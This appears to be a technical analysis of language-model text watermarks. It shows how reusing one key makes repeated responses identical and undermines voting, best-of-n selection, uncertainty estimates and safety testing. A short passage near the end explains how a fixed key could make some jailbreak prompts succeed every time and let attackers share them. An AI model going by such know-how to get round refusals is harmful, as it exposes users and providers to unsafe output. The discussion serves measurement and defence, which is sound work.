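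The second study was smaller and more controlled. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from a collection of requests for simple explanations. The answers came from Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model from Google. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Sander and colleagues later found no perceptible difference for their own watermark in 6,000 comparisons across five languages.

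All of these tests measure the average quality of single responses, which dependence between responses does not affect. Suppose 100 people ask the same question and the model gives a good answer 70% of the time. If the answers are independent, about 70 people are satisfied, give or take about 5. If a watermark gives all 100 people the same answer, there is a 70% chance that everyone is satisfied and a 30% chance that no one is, depending on the key. Over thousands of different questions, about 70% of people are satisfied in both cases.

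This is why neither of Google's studies could reveal dependence, however many responses they included. In the Gemini experiment, dependence would have made the results vary more across questions, but the published analysis compares only overall rates. In the rater study, each comparison included only one watermarked answer.

The theorem averages over keys, but a live service may use only one. This hardly affects average quality, because millions of responses contain many different contexts, each with its own seed, so averaging over responses has much the same effect as averaging over keys. This no longer holds when many responses share the same contexts.

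### Whether an unchanged distribution is the right goal

Zhai, Shang and colleagues, in *A Distortion-minimization Watermarking Framework for Large Language Models*, reject distortion-freeness as a goal. They argue that methods preserving token probabilities do not account for the structure of sentences and paragraphs, so the text can be reasonable locally but unnatural as a whole. They also consider a truly distortion-free watermark unattainable, and propose altering the text where changes do the least harm. Their method is more likely to change sentences that fit poorly with what came before, or that the model could have written in many different ways.

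The first argument is correct about the single-token guarantee. In a loop, for example, every token has the right probability on average, but the paragraph is useless. The argument is wrong about the single-response guarantee, which covers the probability of entire texts. If 2% of a model's ordinary responses contradict themselves halfway through, then 2% of the watermarked responses do too. The same is true of any flaw in coherence, argument or style that a reader could find in one response, including flaws nobody has thought to measure. Yossef and colleagues see this as an important practical advantage, because a provider does not have to repeat every benchmark after adding the watermark.

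The proof above shows that a context history is enough to achieve the goal for one response, provided that the pseudorandom function works as intended. Wu and colleagues proved an impossibility result, but it concerns the strong level, when several responses reuse the same keys.

Zhai and colleagues' experiments do not settle the matter. They compared their watermark with human writing and with three other watermarks that hide messages in text, but their fluency comparison left out the same model without a watermark. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. The watermarked text scored about as well as human writing and sometimes slightly better. However, low perplexity is weak evidence of quality, since a text that repeats one sentence forever is also easy to predict.

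Part of the objection still holds, because leaving the distribution unchanged preserves a model's faults along with its strengths. A watermark that steered the model away from clumsy sentences could in principle improve the text. A provider might reasonably prefer such a watermark, but it would have to show by testing that the changes improved every kind of text its customers ask for.

The defence of the single-response guarantee covers every quality that a reader can judge from one response, but not the variety among several responses. Ten answers to the same question can each be typical of the model and still all be the same.

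## Why many responses under one key are not independent

Suppose two people ask a chatbot to suggest a name for a cat, in exactly the same words, and the provider uses Gumbel-max sampling with one key. The prompts are identical, so the model computes the same probabilities for the first token of both responses. The keyed contexts are also identical, so the pseudorandom function returns the same numbers and the sampler picks the same token. Both responses now begin the same way, so the same thing happens at each later token, and both people get the same name.

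The single-response guarantee still holds because it averages over keys. If the model would suggest "Luna" 30% of the time, then 30% of all keys give "Luna" to everybody who asks, and the rest give it to nobody.

A key collision occurs when two sampling steps use the same key and the same keyed context, and therefore the same pseudorandom numbers. A context history prevents collisions within a response, but if the provider clears the history after each response, collisions can still occur between responses.

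In *GumbelSoft*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model each of 20 prompts 50 times. With Gumbel-max sampling, the responses scored 1.000, the maximum, on Self-BLEU, which measures how much each response overlaps with the others. Only 1.7% of the two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with at most 2% for 50 copies of a single text.

Guo and colleagues proved that when each response has its own context history, all responses to a prompt are identical up to the first position where a keyed context repeats within the response. At that position, the sampler switches to ordinary randomness, and the responses can diverge. Short answers rarely contain such a repeat. With vLLM's default watermark, ten short answers to the same trivia question were identical for 99.9% of questions, compared with 36% without a watermark.

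### The comparison with the digits of pi

Anthropic compares its watermark to a board game such as Monopoly in which the players, instead of rolling a die, read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen digit, such as the 1,012,845th after the decimal point. The game feels just as random to the players, but anyone who knows pi and sees the list of moves can work out where they came from.

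The comparison is accurate for one game. The starting digit corresponds to the key. Averaged over all starting digits, the moves are as random as dice rolls if the digits of pi behave like random numbers.

The comparison fails if every game begins at the same digit, because every game then has the same sequence of rolls. If the first player opens with a 6 in one game, the first player opens with a 6 in all of them. Players at a single table wouldn't notice, but two groups who compared their games would notice at once. A statistician estimating how often the opening roll is a 6 would learn no more from a thousand games than from one. Anthropic describes only a single game, so its comparison is not evidence about how it manages Claude's keys.

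Some watermarks compute the random value used to choose each token from the key and the preceding tokens, say the last four. Two responses under the same key can then start differently and still share random values. Whenever the same four tokens appear in both, the watermark uses the same random value to choose the next token.

If the supply of digits is limited, games can share digits even when each one starts at a new random point. Suppose the players use a book with a million digits, and each game takes 200 rolls. Any two games have a 0.04% chance of overlapping. But a thousand games form about 500,000 pairs, so about 200 pairs would share some digits.

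### How much a fixed key changes the distribution

To measure the effect of a collision on one token, Wu and colleagues take the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the distribution under a given key, and average it over all keys. In the weather example, the model gives "gray" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2. With Gumbel-max or inverse transform sampling, half of all keys make "gray" certain. This moves 0.5 of the probability from the other two words to "gray", so the distance is 0.5. Another 30% of keys make "overcast" certain, at a distance of 0.7, and the remaining 20% make "windy" certain, at a distance of 0.8. The average is

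0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.62.

In general, Wu and colleagues proved that the expected distance for these two rules is

1 − (sum of p(x)² over all tokens).

If one token has a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, the distance is only about 0.04. Collisions therefore do the most damage when the model is uncertain, which is also when variety between responses matters.

Two ordinary draws agree with a probability equal to the sum in this formula, which is 0.38 in the weather example. Draws that share a seed always agree, so a collision raises the probability of agreement by 0.62, which equals the distance.

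The same number measures how easy the watermark is to detect. Gumbel-max sampling leaves evidence of 1 − p(x) in a chosen token x, and the number is the average of this evidence over the tokens the model might choose. A token that gives the detector twice as much evidence is also distorted twice as much in a collision. Wu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the strength of a watermark and its bias under collisions.

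Sampling rules that keep some ordinary randomness do less damage. One of them, permute-reweight, arranges the tokens in a keyed random order on the line from 0 to 1, removes the first half of the line, doubles the probability of what remains, and draws from that. Wu and colleagues proved that its expected distance is never larger than that of Gumbel-max sampling. In the weather example, the expected distance is about 0.43 for permute-reweight and about 0.16 for a single round of tournament sampling. Additional tournament rounds increase it.

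### What the impossibility result rules out

No sampling rule can bring the distance to zero and still leave a watermark. Suppose two responses to the same prompt use the same seed for their first token. Let p be the model's probability for some token, and let q be its probability under a given key. Under that key, the probability that both responses begin with the token is q². The multi-response guarantee requires the average of q² over keys to equal p², while the single-token guarantee already requires the average of q to equal p. The average of q² minus the square of the average of q is the variance of q, so both conditions can hold only if the variance is zero. Then q equals p under every key, so the key has no influence on the token and there is no watermark to detect.

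In the weather example, with a mild watermark of one tournament round, two responses that share a seed both contain "gray" 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for two ordinary responses.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a watermark cannot satisfy the multi-response guarantee under key collisions. They argue that collisions are inevitable because every existing scheme has a finite number of seeds for each key. They also argue that using a new key for every response would not help, because the detector would have to try so many keys that it would flag nearly every text.

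The proof is correct, but the argument that collisions are inevitable is weaker. There are about 4 × 10²¹ possible four-token contexts, so a provider would not run out of them soon if they occurred equally often. Collisions happen much earlier because people ask similar questions and models use stock phrases. When a provider receives the same prompt twice, the first collision is at the first token of the second response.

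A finite supply forces collisions only if the sampler watermarks every token. The sampler can avoid them by skipping the watermark at any context that an earlier response used. Guo and colleagues proved that the joint distribution of several responses differs from that of independent draws, in total variation distance, by at most the probability of a collision. The reasoning is the same as for repeated contexts within one response. If the sampler never reuses a keyed context, the responses are therefore exactly independent, even though they share one key.

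Hu and colleagues had already proved this for batches of responses, and it is consistent with Wu and colleagues' own theorems. Under one of these theorems, the multi-response guarantee holds when there are no collisions, and Wu and colleagues do not rule out a scheme that avoids collisions.

*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) states a broader version without the condition about collisions. According to their theorem, no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when users repeat the same prompt under a fixed key. The theorem holds for samplers without a memory, the only kind their definitions describe. For such a sampler, the prompt and the key determine one distribution, and every response is a draw from it. A sampler that records which contexts it has used can keep the responses independent and still watermark many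 of their tokens.

Because the memory lets each keyed context supply evidence only once, later responses to the same prompt contain fewer and fewer unused contexts. If the provider never clears the memory, the responses stay independent, but eventually they carry almost no watermark.

### Measurements on 1,000 prompts

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed key with summaries and English-to-Romanian translations. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated 100 responses with the watermark and 100 without it, and compared the average score of the two batches. They then averaged the size of this gap over all prompts, ignoring whether the watermarked batch scored higher or lower. Two unwatermarked batches also differ by chance, so they measured that gap as a baseline:

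| Second batch | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Summaries, perplexity | Translations, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark (baseline) | 0.0070 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Permute-reweight | 0.0093 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Inverse transform sampling | 0.0494 | 1.78 | 5.54 |
| Gumbel-max sampling | 0.0488 | 1.89 | 5.64 |
| Green list, 2.0 added to scores | 0.0194 | 2.08 | 3.78 |

ROUGE-1, like BLEU, measures overlap with texts written by people.

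For Gumbel-max sampling, the gap is about six to seven times the baseline. Simple statistics predict nearly the same ratio for 100 identical responses. The average of 100 independent responses has one hundredth of the variance of a single response, while the average of 100 copies has the full variance. The gap between a batch of copies and an independent batch should therefore exceed the baseline by a factor of about

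√((1 + 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.01)) ≈ 7.1.

The same calculation suggests that 100 responses with permute-reweight are worth roughly 25 to 50 independent ones, depending on the score.

The perplexity gaps for Gumbel-max sampling and the green-list watermark are similar in size but have different causes. In tests with one response per prompt, the green-list watermark raised average perplexity from 6.4 to 8.5, and this increase of 2.1 accounts for its whole gap. Gumbel-max sampling left the average almost unchanged, at 6.4. Its gap arises because, with 100 responses per prompt, the whole batch is unusually good for some prompts and unusually bad for others. These deviations largely cancel out over many prompts.

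Wu, Cui and colleagues included this comparison in a benchmark that subtracts the baseline from the watermark's gap. They also proved a limit on how large the remainder can get by chance. With 1,000 prompts, 100 responses each and a score between 0 and 1, a remainder due to chance alone stays below about 0.021 at least 95% of the time. The ROUGE-1 remainder is 0.042 for Gumbel-max sampling, which is clearly more than noise, and 0.002 for permute-reweight, which this rather conservative test cannot distinguish from zero.

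Collisions can also occur between responses to different prompts. Wu and colleagues generated one response per prompt and found no significant change in average quality for summaries, as the single-response guarantee predicts. In translation, however, the unwatermarked model averaged 0.268 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, while Gumbel-max sampling averaged 0.307. With 1,999 test sentences, chance would normally produce a difference of about 0.006. One possible explanation is that the first token of every translation has the same, empty keyed context, so a single draw of pseudorandom numbers influences how all the translations begin. Permute-reweight, which relies less on the key, averaged 0.267.

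### How answer templates bring responses back together

Longer responses to the same prompt do diverge, either because a context repeats and the sampler uses ordinary randomness, or because the provider leaves the first few tokens unwatermarked. Their later token choices can still be dependent, because the keyed context covers only the last few tokens. Responses that agree on those tokens share a seed again, however different their earlier text is.

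Guo and colleagues found that responses regularly share the same keyed context just before the answer. Suppose a developer asks for reasoning followed by a line that begins with "Final answer:", or for structured data with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning is worded differently in each response, but the label before the answer is the same. If the label fills the whole keyed context, the context contains none of the reasoning, and the model uses the same pseudorandom numbers to choose the first token of every answer.

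They call such a label a template funnel. Their proposition assumes a fixed key and a seed determined by that key and the context, which is the last h tokens of the response. If every response is certain to contain the same run of at least h tokens right before a decision, and this context has not occurred earlier in the response, then any two responses use the same seed at that decision, whatever came before the run.

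Adding random characters to each prompt therefore fails as a precaution. It can make the responses start differently, but it does not change the label. Leaving the beginning of each response unwatermarked fails for the same reason.

Guo and colleagues tested the length condition on a toy model and found that making the shared run one token too short removed almost all of the effect. The model had a vocabulary of 64 tokens, and each response consisted of 12 random tokens, a shared run and one answer token. They scored agreement between answers on a scale where 0% is the level expected from ordinary sampling and 100% means that the answers always match. With four-token contexts, a shared run of four tokens gave 100%, and a run of three gave 1.2%. The prediction for three was 1.6%, or 1 in 64, because the one remaining token in the context can match by accident.

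Real text has less definite boundaries. In a test of Qwen2.5-7B on 300 trivia questions, the watermark caused extra agreement even when the label before the answer was only one token long. On the same scale, this extra agreement was 44% for two-token contexts, 28% for four-token contexts and 9% for eight-token contexts. The responses had already stated their answer in the reasoning, after shared stock phrases that also acted as templates. For eight-token contexts, the extra agreement rose to 19% with a seven-token label and 15% with a ten-token label, both long enough to fill the context. A longer context therefore helps, but a developer who asks for a longer label can undo part of the benefit.

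The two responses do not need to have exactly the same probabilities at the answer. With Gumbel-max sampling and a shared seed, they choose the same token with probability at least

(1 − d) / (1 + d),

where d is the total variation distance between their two distributions. Suppose one response gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then d is 0.1, and the responses agree at least 82% of the time. The exact figure for this example is 87%, while independent draws would agree 41% of the time. In terms of the alarm clocks, the change in probabilities makes some clocks a little faster and others a little slower, and usually the same one still goes off first.

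In other applications this stability is an advantage. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) considers two parties who share random numbers but cannot communicate, and who want to draw the same item as often as possible from different distributions. Even with communication, they could agree at most 1 − d of the time, or 90% in the example. Gumbel sampling comes close to this limit, and for every pair of distributions it does at least as well as Weighted MinHash, an older method. The paper recommends it for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens to speed up a larger one, because the final text for a given random seed is then the same whichever small model is used. A watermark that reuses its seeds creates the same agreement between responses that are supposed to be independent.

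### How much agreement templates add

Guo and colleagues also derived a formula for the probability that two responses give the same answer:

P(same answer) = S + ρκ(1 − S).

S is the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which is how often independent responses agree. The two responses have the same keyed context at the answer with probability ρ, and when they do, they use the same pseudorandom numbers with probability κ. With one fixed key, κ is 1, and some of the remedies lower it.

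The formula combines two cases. With probability ρκ, the responses share their random numbers and must agree. Otherwise, they agree with the usual probability S. The term 1 − S is the distance that Wu and colleagues calculated for a single collision, so the extra agreement is that distance multiplied by the probability of a collision.

Suppose the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that S is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If the responses collide 90% of the time under a fixed key, the probability of agreement is

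0.46 + 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.946.

Two responses that would agree slightly less than half the time without the watermark agree almost always when they are generated under the same key. Someone unaware of the watermark would conclude that the model was very sure of its answer.

By the same formula, if an application draws K responses and counts the votes for one answer, the variance of the vote share is 1 + (K − 1)ρκ times what it would be with independent responses. For ten responses and a collision probability of 0.9, this factor is 9.1, so the ten responses estimate the answer's probability about as precisely as 10/9.1, or 1.1, independent ones.

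On average over keys, the first answer still gets 60% of the votes. If the ten responses were independent, its share would typically differ from 60% by about 15 percentage points. With the collisions, it typically differs by 47 points, almost as much as with a single response. Under most keys, one answer gets nearly all the votes, and under some keys that answer is wrong.

Drawing more responses does not solve the problem, because the equivalent number of independent responses can never exceed 1/(ρκ). The following table uses the same three answers and a fixed key:

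| Collision probability | Two responses agree | 10 responses are worth | 100 responses are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 49% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a collision probability of 5% matters for an application that draws many responses. It removes more than four fifths of the value of 100 responses, but it barely changes how often two responses agree, so checking a few pairs would probably not reveal it.

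Tournament sampling leaves some randomness at a collision, so the effect is smaller. Guo and colleagues tested five models on trivia questions. On average, a fixed Gumbel-max key produced 85% of the possible extra agreement, while their implementation of SynthID-Text, with thirty rounds and four-token contexts, produced 44%.

The agreement formula assumes that the responses have the same probabilities when they reach the answer. This is reasonable for a trivia question where the model is guessing, but not for a mathematics problem where the reasoning has already produced a result. If the reasoning gives 41 in one response and 42 in another, the model will write those different answers even if the responses share a seed at that point. The distance d between the two distributions is then close to 1, so the lower bound on agreement is close to zero. Any dependence between such answers has to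 come from collisions earlier in the reasoning, where the responses use the same stock phrases and the model can still continue in different ways.

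## What this does to methods that sample many answers

Developers often ask a model the same question several times, then take a vote, pick the best answer, or treat disagreement as a warning that the model is guessing. All three methods assume the answers are independent draws from the model. A watermark with one fixed key can break that assumption without any visible sign.

### Voting, selection and disagreement

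Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and two wrong answers 30% and 10% of the time. The most common of ten independent answers is right about 84% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. If the ten answers are copies of one another, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single answer.

Best-of-n selection generates n candidate answers and uses a separate program to choose one. The program may be a reward model, trained to predict human ratings, or a set of tests that a piece of code must pass. Selection helps only if the candidates differ in quality.

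Uncertainty estimates use the disagreement itself. The simplest is the vote share, the fraction of answers that match the most common one. Semantic entropy is more refined. It groups answers that mean the same thing, however they are worded, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If six answers name Paris, three Lyon and one Marseille, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

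If all ten sampled answers mean the same thing, the measured variation in meaning is zero, which normally suggests that the model knows the answer. Ten copies of one answer also give zero, whether or not the model knows the answer.

### Ten answers under vLLM's default watermark

Guo and colleagues measured the damage in November 2026. They first ran the watermark that ships with vLLM 0.30 on Qwen2.5-7B, sampling ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1. The prompts were 600 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 600 school math problems from GSM8K. The model answered directly, reasoned before answering, or filled in a JSON form with one field for its reasoning and another for its answer. Each result is an average over three runs, each with its own key.

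The vote share was judged as a measure of confidence using a score called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen question the majority got right has a higher vote share than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A perfect measure scores 100% and a useless one 50%.

| Task | Ten identical responses, without → with watermark | Majority answer correct | AUROC of the vote share |
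|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, short answer | 36% → 99.9% | 57.1% → 54.7% | 83% → 50% |
| Trivia, reasoning first | 2% → 88% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 87% → 52% |
| Trivia, JSON | 0% → 99% | 59.3% → 54.4% | 85% → 50% |
| Mathematics, reasoning first | 0% → 8% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 89% → 82% |
| Mathematics, JSON | 0% → 23% | 92.8% → 88.3% | 91% → 76% |

On the short trivia questions, the vote share was 100% for nearly every question, which made it useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The majority answer was correct only 54.7% of the time, so on about 45% of the questions all ten responses agreed on a wrong answer. If a company using this watermark sent a question to a human expert whenever fewer than nine of ten answers agreed, it would almost never call the expert.

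The loss of accuracy cancels the benefit of voting, even though it looks small next to the loss of the warning signal. For a wider comparison, Guo and colleagues wrote their own sampler with vLLM's default settings and ran it on five models from three families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On trivia, a vote among ten unwatermarked answers was 5.5 percentage points more accurate on average than a single one. With the fixed key, the vote among ten was 6.1 points less accurate than the unwatermarked vote, so a developer would pay for ten answers and get roughly the accuracy of one unwatermarked answer.

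Semantic entropy did no better than the vote share. Without a watermark, its AUROC on trivia was between 84% and 87% for every model and format, and the fixed key lowered it by 18 to 33 points.

Mathematics is affected less because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it down, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models. For Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K in JSON format, 36% of requests produced ten identical responses, and the AUROC of the vote share fell by 17 points.

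The pattern was different on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. The fixed key lowered the accuracy of the vote by 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.3 for Olmo-3-7B in JSON format. The AUROC fell by only 2.2 and 3.9 points, and few requests produced ten identical responses. A developer who checked only for exact duplicates, or only whether the vote share still predicted correctness, could easily miss the drop in accuracy.

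These experiments used the settings in which independence matters most. Temperature 1 without truncation keeps all of the model's randomness, and a 7-billion-parameter model has to guess at many trivia questions. A stronger model that knows the answers would give the same answer ten times even without the watermark, so the watermark would do less harm. The responses were also short, with limits of 160 tokens for trivia, 400 for GSM8K and 1,024 for MATH-500. Larger models that reason for thousands of tokens have more opportunities to diverge, but these results don't show how much that helps. Guo and colleagues list larger models and code generation as untested.

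### SynthID-Text does less damage

The wider comparison included SynthID-Text, in the implementation by Guo and colleagues. Its tournament keeps some ordinary randomness, and the results were correspondingly milder:

| Average over five models | vLLM's default method | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical responses, trivia with reasoning | 67% | 27% |
| Change in accuracy of the vote, trivia | −6.1 points | −3.7 points |
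| Change in AUROC of semantic entropy, trivia | −27.8 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in coverage, all tasks | −8.2 points | −4.4 points |

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of the ten responses is correct.

A milder effect can still be harmful. Guo and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model, task and format against a set tolerance: the vote could lose at most 1.5 points of accuracy, and the AUROC of the vote share could not fall by a clearly measurable amount. SynthID-Text and vLLM's default method each stayed within that tolerance in only one combination.

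Gumbel-max sampling does worse for a theoretical reason. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) treat a watermark as the solution to the optimisation problem of making text as detectable as possible within a limit on distortion. The limit can apply to the average over keys or to each key separately. They prove that if it applies only to the average, the most detectable watermark always produces the same text for a given prompt. Gumbel-max sampling is a watermark of this kind. A single tournament round solves the problem with a limit on how far each key may move the probabilities, which leaves room for variety.

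Gemini and Claude both use versions of SynthID-Text, so these figures are the nearest available evidence about them. The figures are only a rough guide, because the effect depends on how Google and Anthropic manage their keys and context histories.

### Why best-of-n gains nothing from copies

When all ten sampled answers are identical, even an excellent selector cannot improve the result.

Even a perfect selector cannot pick a correct answer if none was sampled, so coverage limits how much selection can achieve. If each answer has a 20% chance of being correct, ten independent answers include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, while ten copies of one answer still have only a 20% chance. The average loss in coverage is smaller on real benchmarks because they mix easy and hard questions. Guo and colleagues found that vLLM's default method lowered coverage by up to 21.9 points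 and SynthID-Text by up to 11.9, both with Olmo-3-7B on trivia.

Sampling many candidates also helps much less when they are similar, even when they are not identical. Suppose a reward model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of ten independent candidates then scores an expected 1.54σ above average. If any two candidates have scores with correlation r, all the scores share a common part. Selection can't exploit that part because it raises or lowers every score equally, so the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.9, the expected gain from ten candidates is 0.49σ, less than the 0.56σ from two independent candidates.

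The same thing happens when a person does best-of-n by hand, asking again in the same words after disliking an answer. Fu and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that users become frustrated if a chatbot repeats the same recommendation each time they ask.

### Can a distortion-free watermark change safety scores?

The damage described so far comes from combining several responses. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) report in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* that watermarks also change how truthful and safe single responses are. They tested a green-list watermark and Gumbel-max sampling. A change is expected with the green-list watermark but surprising with Gumbel-max sampling, because under the single-response guarantee its average scores should stay the same.

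The main experiments used four models (Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B) at temperature 1. There were three measures:

- Truthfulness was the score, from 0 to 5, that GPT-4o-Mini gave to answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.
- Safety was the number of unsafe responses to 3,819 harmful prompts.
- Overrefusal was the number of refusals on 680 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process."

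Both watermarks lowered truthfulness for all four models, and the green list lowered it more. The effects on overrefusals and unsafe responses varied by model. With Gumbel-max sampling, Phi-3-Mini's overrefusals rose by 43.5%. Qwen2-7B's fell by 9.1% while its unsafe responses rose by 3.9%. Overrefusal hardly changed for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, though both became less safe.

Verma and colleagues do not make clear whether these percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the 680 harmless prompts without a watermark, so its increase is about 44 refusals if the percentage is relative and about 296 if it is in percentage points. Two ordinary runs would typically differ by about 13 or fewer, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation in either case. The 14.2% increase with the green list could easily be chance if it is relative, because it would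 then amount to only about 14 refusals.

Verma and colleagues attribute the changes under Gumbel-max sampling to the watermark, which they say constrains the randomness of sampling and so alters the path each response takes. Under the guarantee, this cannot explain a lower average score, because if some keys make the model less truthful, others must make it more truthful.

A constraint on randomness can, however, explain why benchmark scores under one particular key differ from the average over keys. The responses to a benchmark's prompts all start in the same keyed context, which is either empty or consists of the markers that open the model's turn in a chat. They therefore all use the same keyed numbers for their first token. This matters a great deal for refusals, because they often begin with "I can't" or "I cannot".

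Suppose 250 of the 680 harmless prompts are borderline, and for each of them the model has a 40% chance of starting its response with "I" and then refusing. Ordinary sampling produces about 100 refusals, give or take 8. With Gumbel-max sampling and a shared first seed, the same keyed number determines whether the model refuses each of these prompts. It refuses all 250 with 40% of keys and none with the other 60%, so the average across keys is still 100. Real prompts have different refusal probabilities, so real results would be less extreme, but the additional refusals from Phi-3-Mini are well within the range this mechanism could produce.

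The same mechanism may explain the higher translation scores that Wu and colleagues found, and the results of Guo and colleagues contain a similar oddity. With SynthID-Text, two Ministral models solved fewer GSM8K problems by vote (down 3.7 and 4.4 points), and their ten answers agreed less often than without a watermark. Collisions between answers to the same problem make them agree more, so the individual answers must have become worse. The cause could be an unlucky set of three keys, since 600 similar problems share many stock phrases, or a flaw in the implementation.

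Chance differences between keys fit the mixed results on safety and refusals, but they fit the results on truthfulness less well. If each key were equally likely to raise or lower the score, the probability of all four models getting worse would be only one in sixteen. That is weak evidence of a real loss. A plausible cause is that the sampler Verma and colleagues describe has no context history, so it can get stuck in loops and does not meet the single-response guarantee. A lower average score would therefore not contradict any theorem.

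The unwatermarked baseline may also contribute. It is itself a sample, and it may have run with slightly different software.

Verma and colleagues do not report results across several keys, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The gap in reward scores became appreciable above a temperature of 0.6 and grew as the temperature rose, which they attribute to a stronger watermark. But an unlucky key or a tendency to loop would produce the same trend, because keyed numbers influence the text only where the model is uncertain. An experiment with twenty keys, a second unwatermarked run, and the context history switched on and off would probably settle the question.

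Even if a watermark causes no distortion on average over keys, a provider may use one key for years, so its users see the effects of that key rather than the average. Yossef and colleagues argued that a distortion-free watermark saves a provider from repeating its benchmarks. But for refusals and other behaviour that depends on the first few tokens, it would be safer to repeat the benchmarks with the key the provider plans to use.

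### Selection as a repair

Verma and colleagues propose to repair the damage with best-of-n selection. The provider generates two to four watermarked candidates and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Standard Gumbel-max sampling produced identical candidates, so they had to change the sampler, and the modified sampler is no longer distortion-free.

The repair worked well by the paper's measures. With four candidates, all four models were about as truthful as without a watermark, or more so, and unsafe responses fell. Choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity instead did not raise the reward for the green-list watermark and raised it only a little for the Gumbel watermark, which suggests that fluency is a poor guide to safety.

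Some of these gains come from choosing among candidates rather than from undoing the watermark's effect, because the comparison is with a single unwatermarked response. Choosing the better of two independent candidates raises the expected reward by 0.56σ with or without a watermark. A company that already uses best-of-n would need to compare four watermarked candidates with four unwatermarked ones.

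### Training, synthetic data and safety tests

Other uses of repeated sampling should suffer in the same way. The consequences below are inferences from the mechanism and not experimental results.

Some forms of reinforcement learning generate a group of responses to one prompt, score them, and make the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. If eight independent responses each have a 50% chance of success, the group contains both successes and failures 99% of the time. If the eight responses are copies, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A laboratory would have little reason to watermark its own training runs, but could do so by accident if it borrowed a vLLM server configured to watermark every request.

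A developer who creates synthetic data by sending one prompt a thousand times could receive far fewer than a thousand different examples. Removing exact duplicates would reveal this problem in short texts, but not the weaker dependence between longer texts, where the shared key favours the same continuation each time a given stock phrase appears.

Safety testers repeat prompts to find rare failures. If a model gives a harmful response to some prompt 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. If all 300 responses are copies of the same response, the chance is 1%, and the tester learns no more from 300 harmless responses than from one.

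Attackers who repeat a prompt face the same obstacle, but a fixed key could also help them. If a thousand attack prompts each succeed 1% of the time without a watermark, none of them is reliable. If a fixed key makes all responses to the same prompt identical, about ten of the prompts succeed on every attempt and the rest always fail. The average success rate is the same, but an attacker who finds one of the ten can share it with others, and it will work for them too. Longer responses may diverge later, but whether a model refuses is usually determined in its first few words, where collisions between responses to the same prompt are most certain. A developer who tested only an unwatermarked copy of the model would measure a 1% success rate for each prompt and could not tell which ten had become reliable.

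## Ways to keep responses independent and what they cost in detection

To keep responses independent, a provider can add ordinary randomness to the choice of each token or use different pseudorandom numbers for each response. Each known method either makes the watermark harder to detect or gives up part of the guarantee.

### Leaving part of the choice to chance

The simplest method is to skip the watermark on randomly chosen tokens. If the sampler skips it for 30% of tokens, two responses in the same context both use the keyed numbers only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, which roughly halves the extra agreement between them. The single-token guarantee still holds, because ordinary and keyed randomness both give each token its proper probability.

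However, the detector now gets 70% as much evidence per token, with the same amount of noise. The amount of text needed for detection is proportional to the inverse square of the evidence per token, so halving the dependence means the detector needs about twice as much text (1/0.49).

Fu and colleagues tested token skipping on 100-token answers from a Llama chat model. Skipping 40% of tokens lowered Self-BLEU, their measure of overlap between answers to the same prompt, from 1.000 to 0.68. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector missed 81% of watermarked answers, up from 57% without skipping.

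The beta-watermark, by Wu and colleagues, is a milder version of permute-reweight. Permute-reweight removes the first half of the probability in the keyed order, while the beta-watermark scales that half down to a total weight of β and scales the second half up to 1 − β. Setting β = 0 gives permute-reweight, and setting β = 0.5 gives no watermark.

The guarantee holds because any order of the tokens is as likely as its reverse, and reversing the order swaps the two halves. Any part of a token's probability that is multiplied by 2β in one order is multiplied by 2(1 − β) in the other. These two factors average 1, so the token keeps its original probability. With a context history inside each response, the single-response guarantee holds too.

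Compared with permute-reweight, the beta-watermark multiplies the evidence per token by 1 − 2β and the extra agreement at a collision by (1 − 2β)². Random skipping has the same tradeoff. At β = 0.3, 16% of the extra agreement remains, and detection requires about six times as much text.

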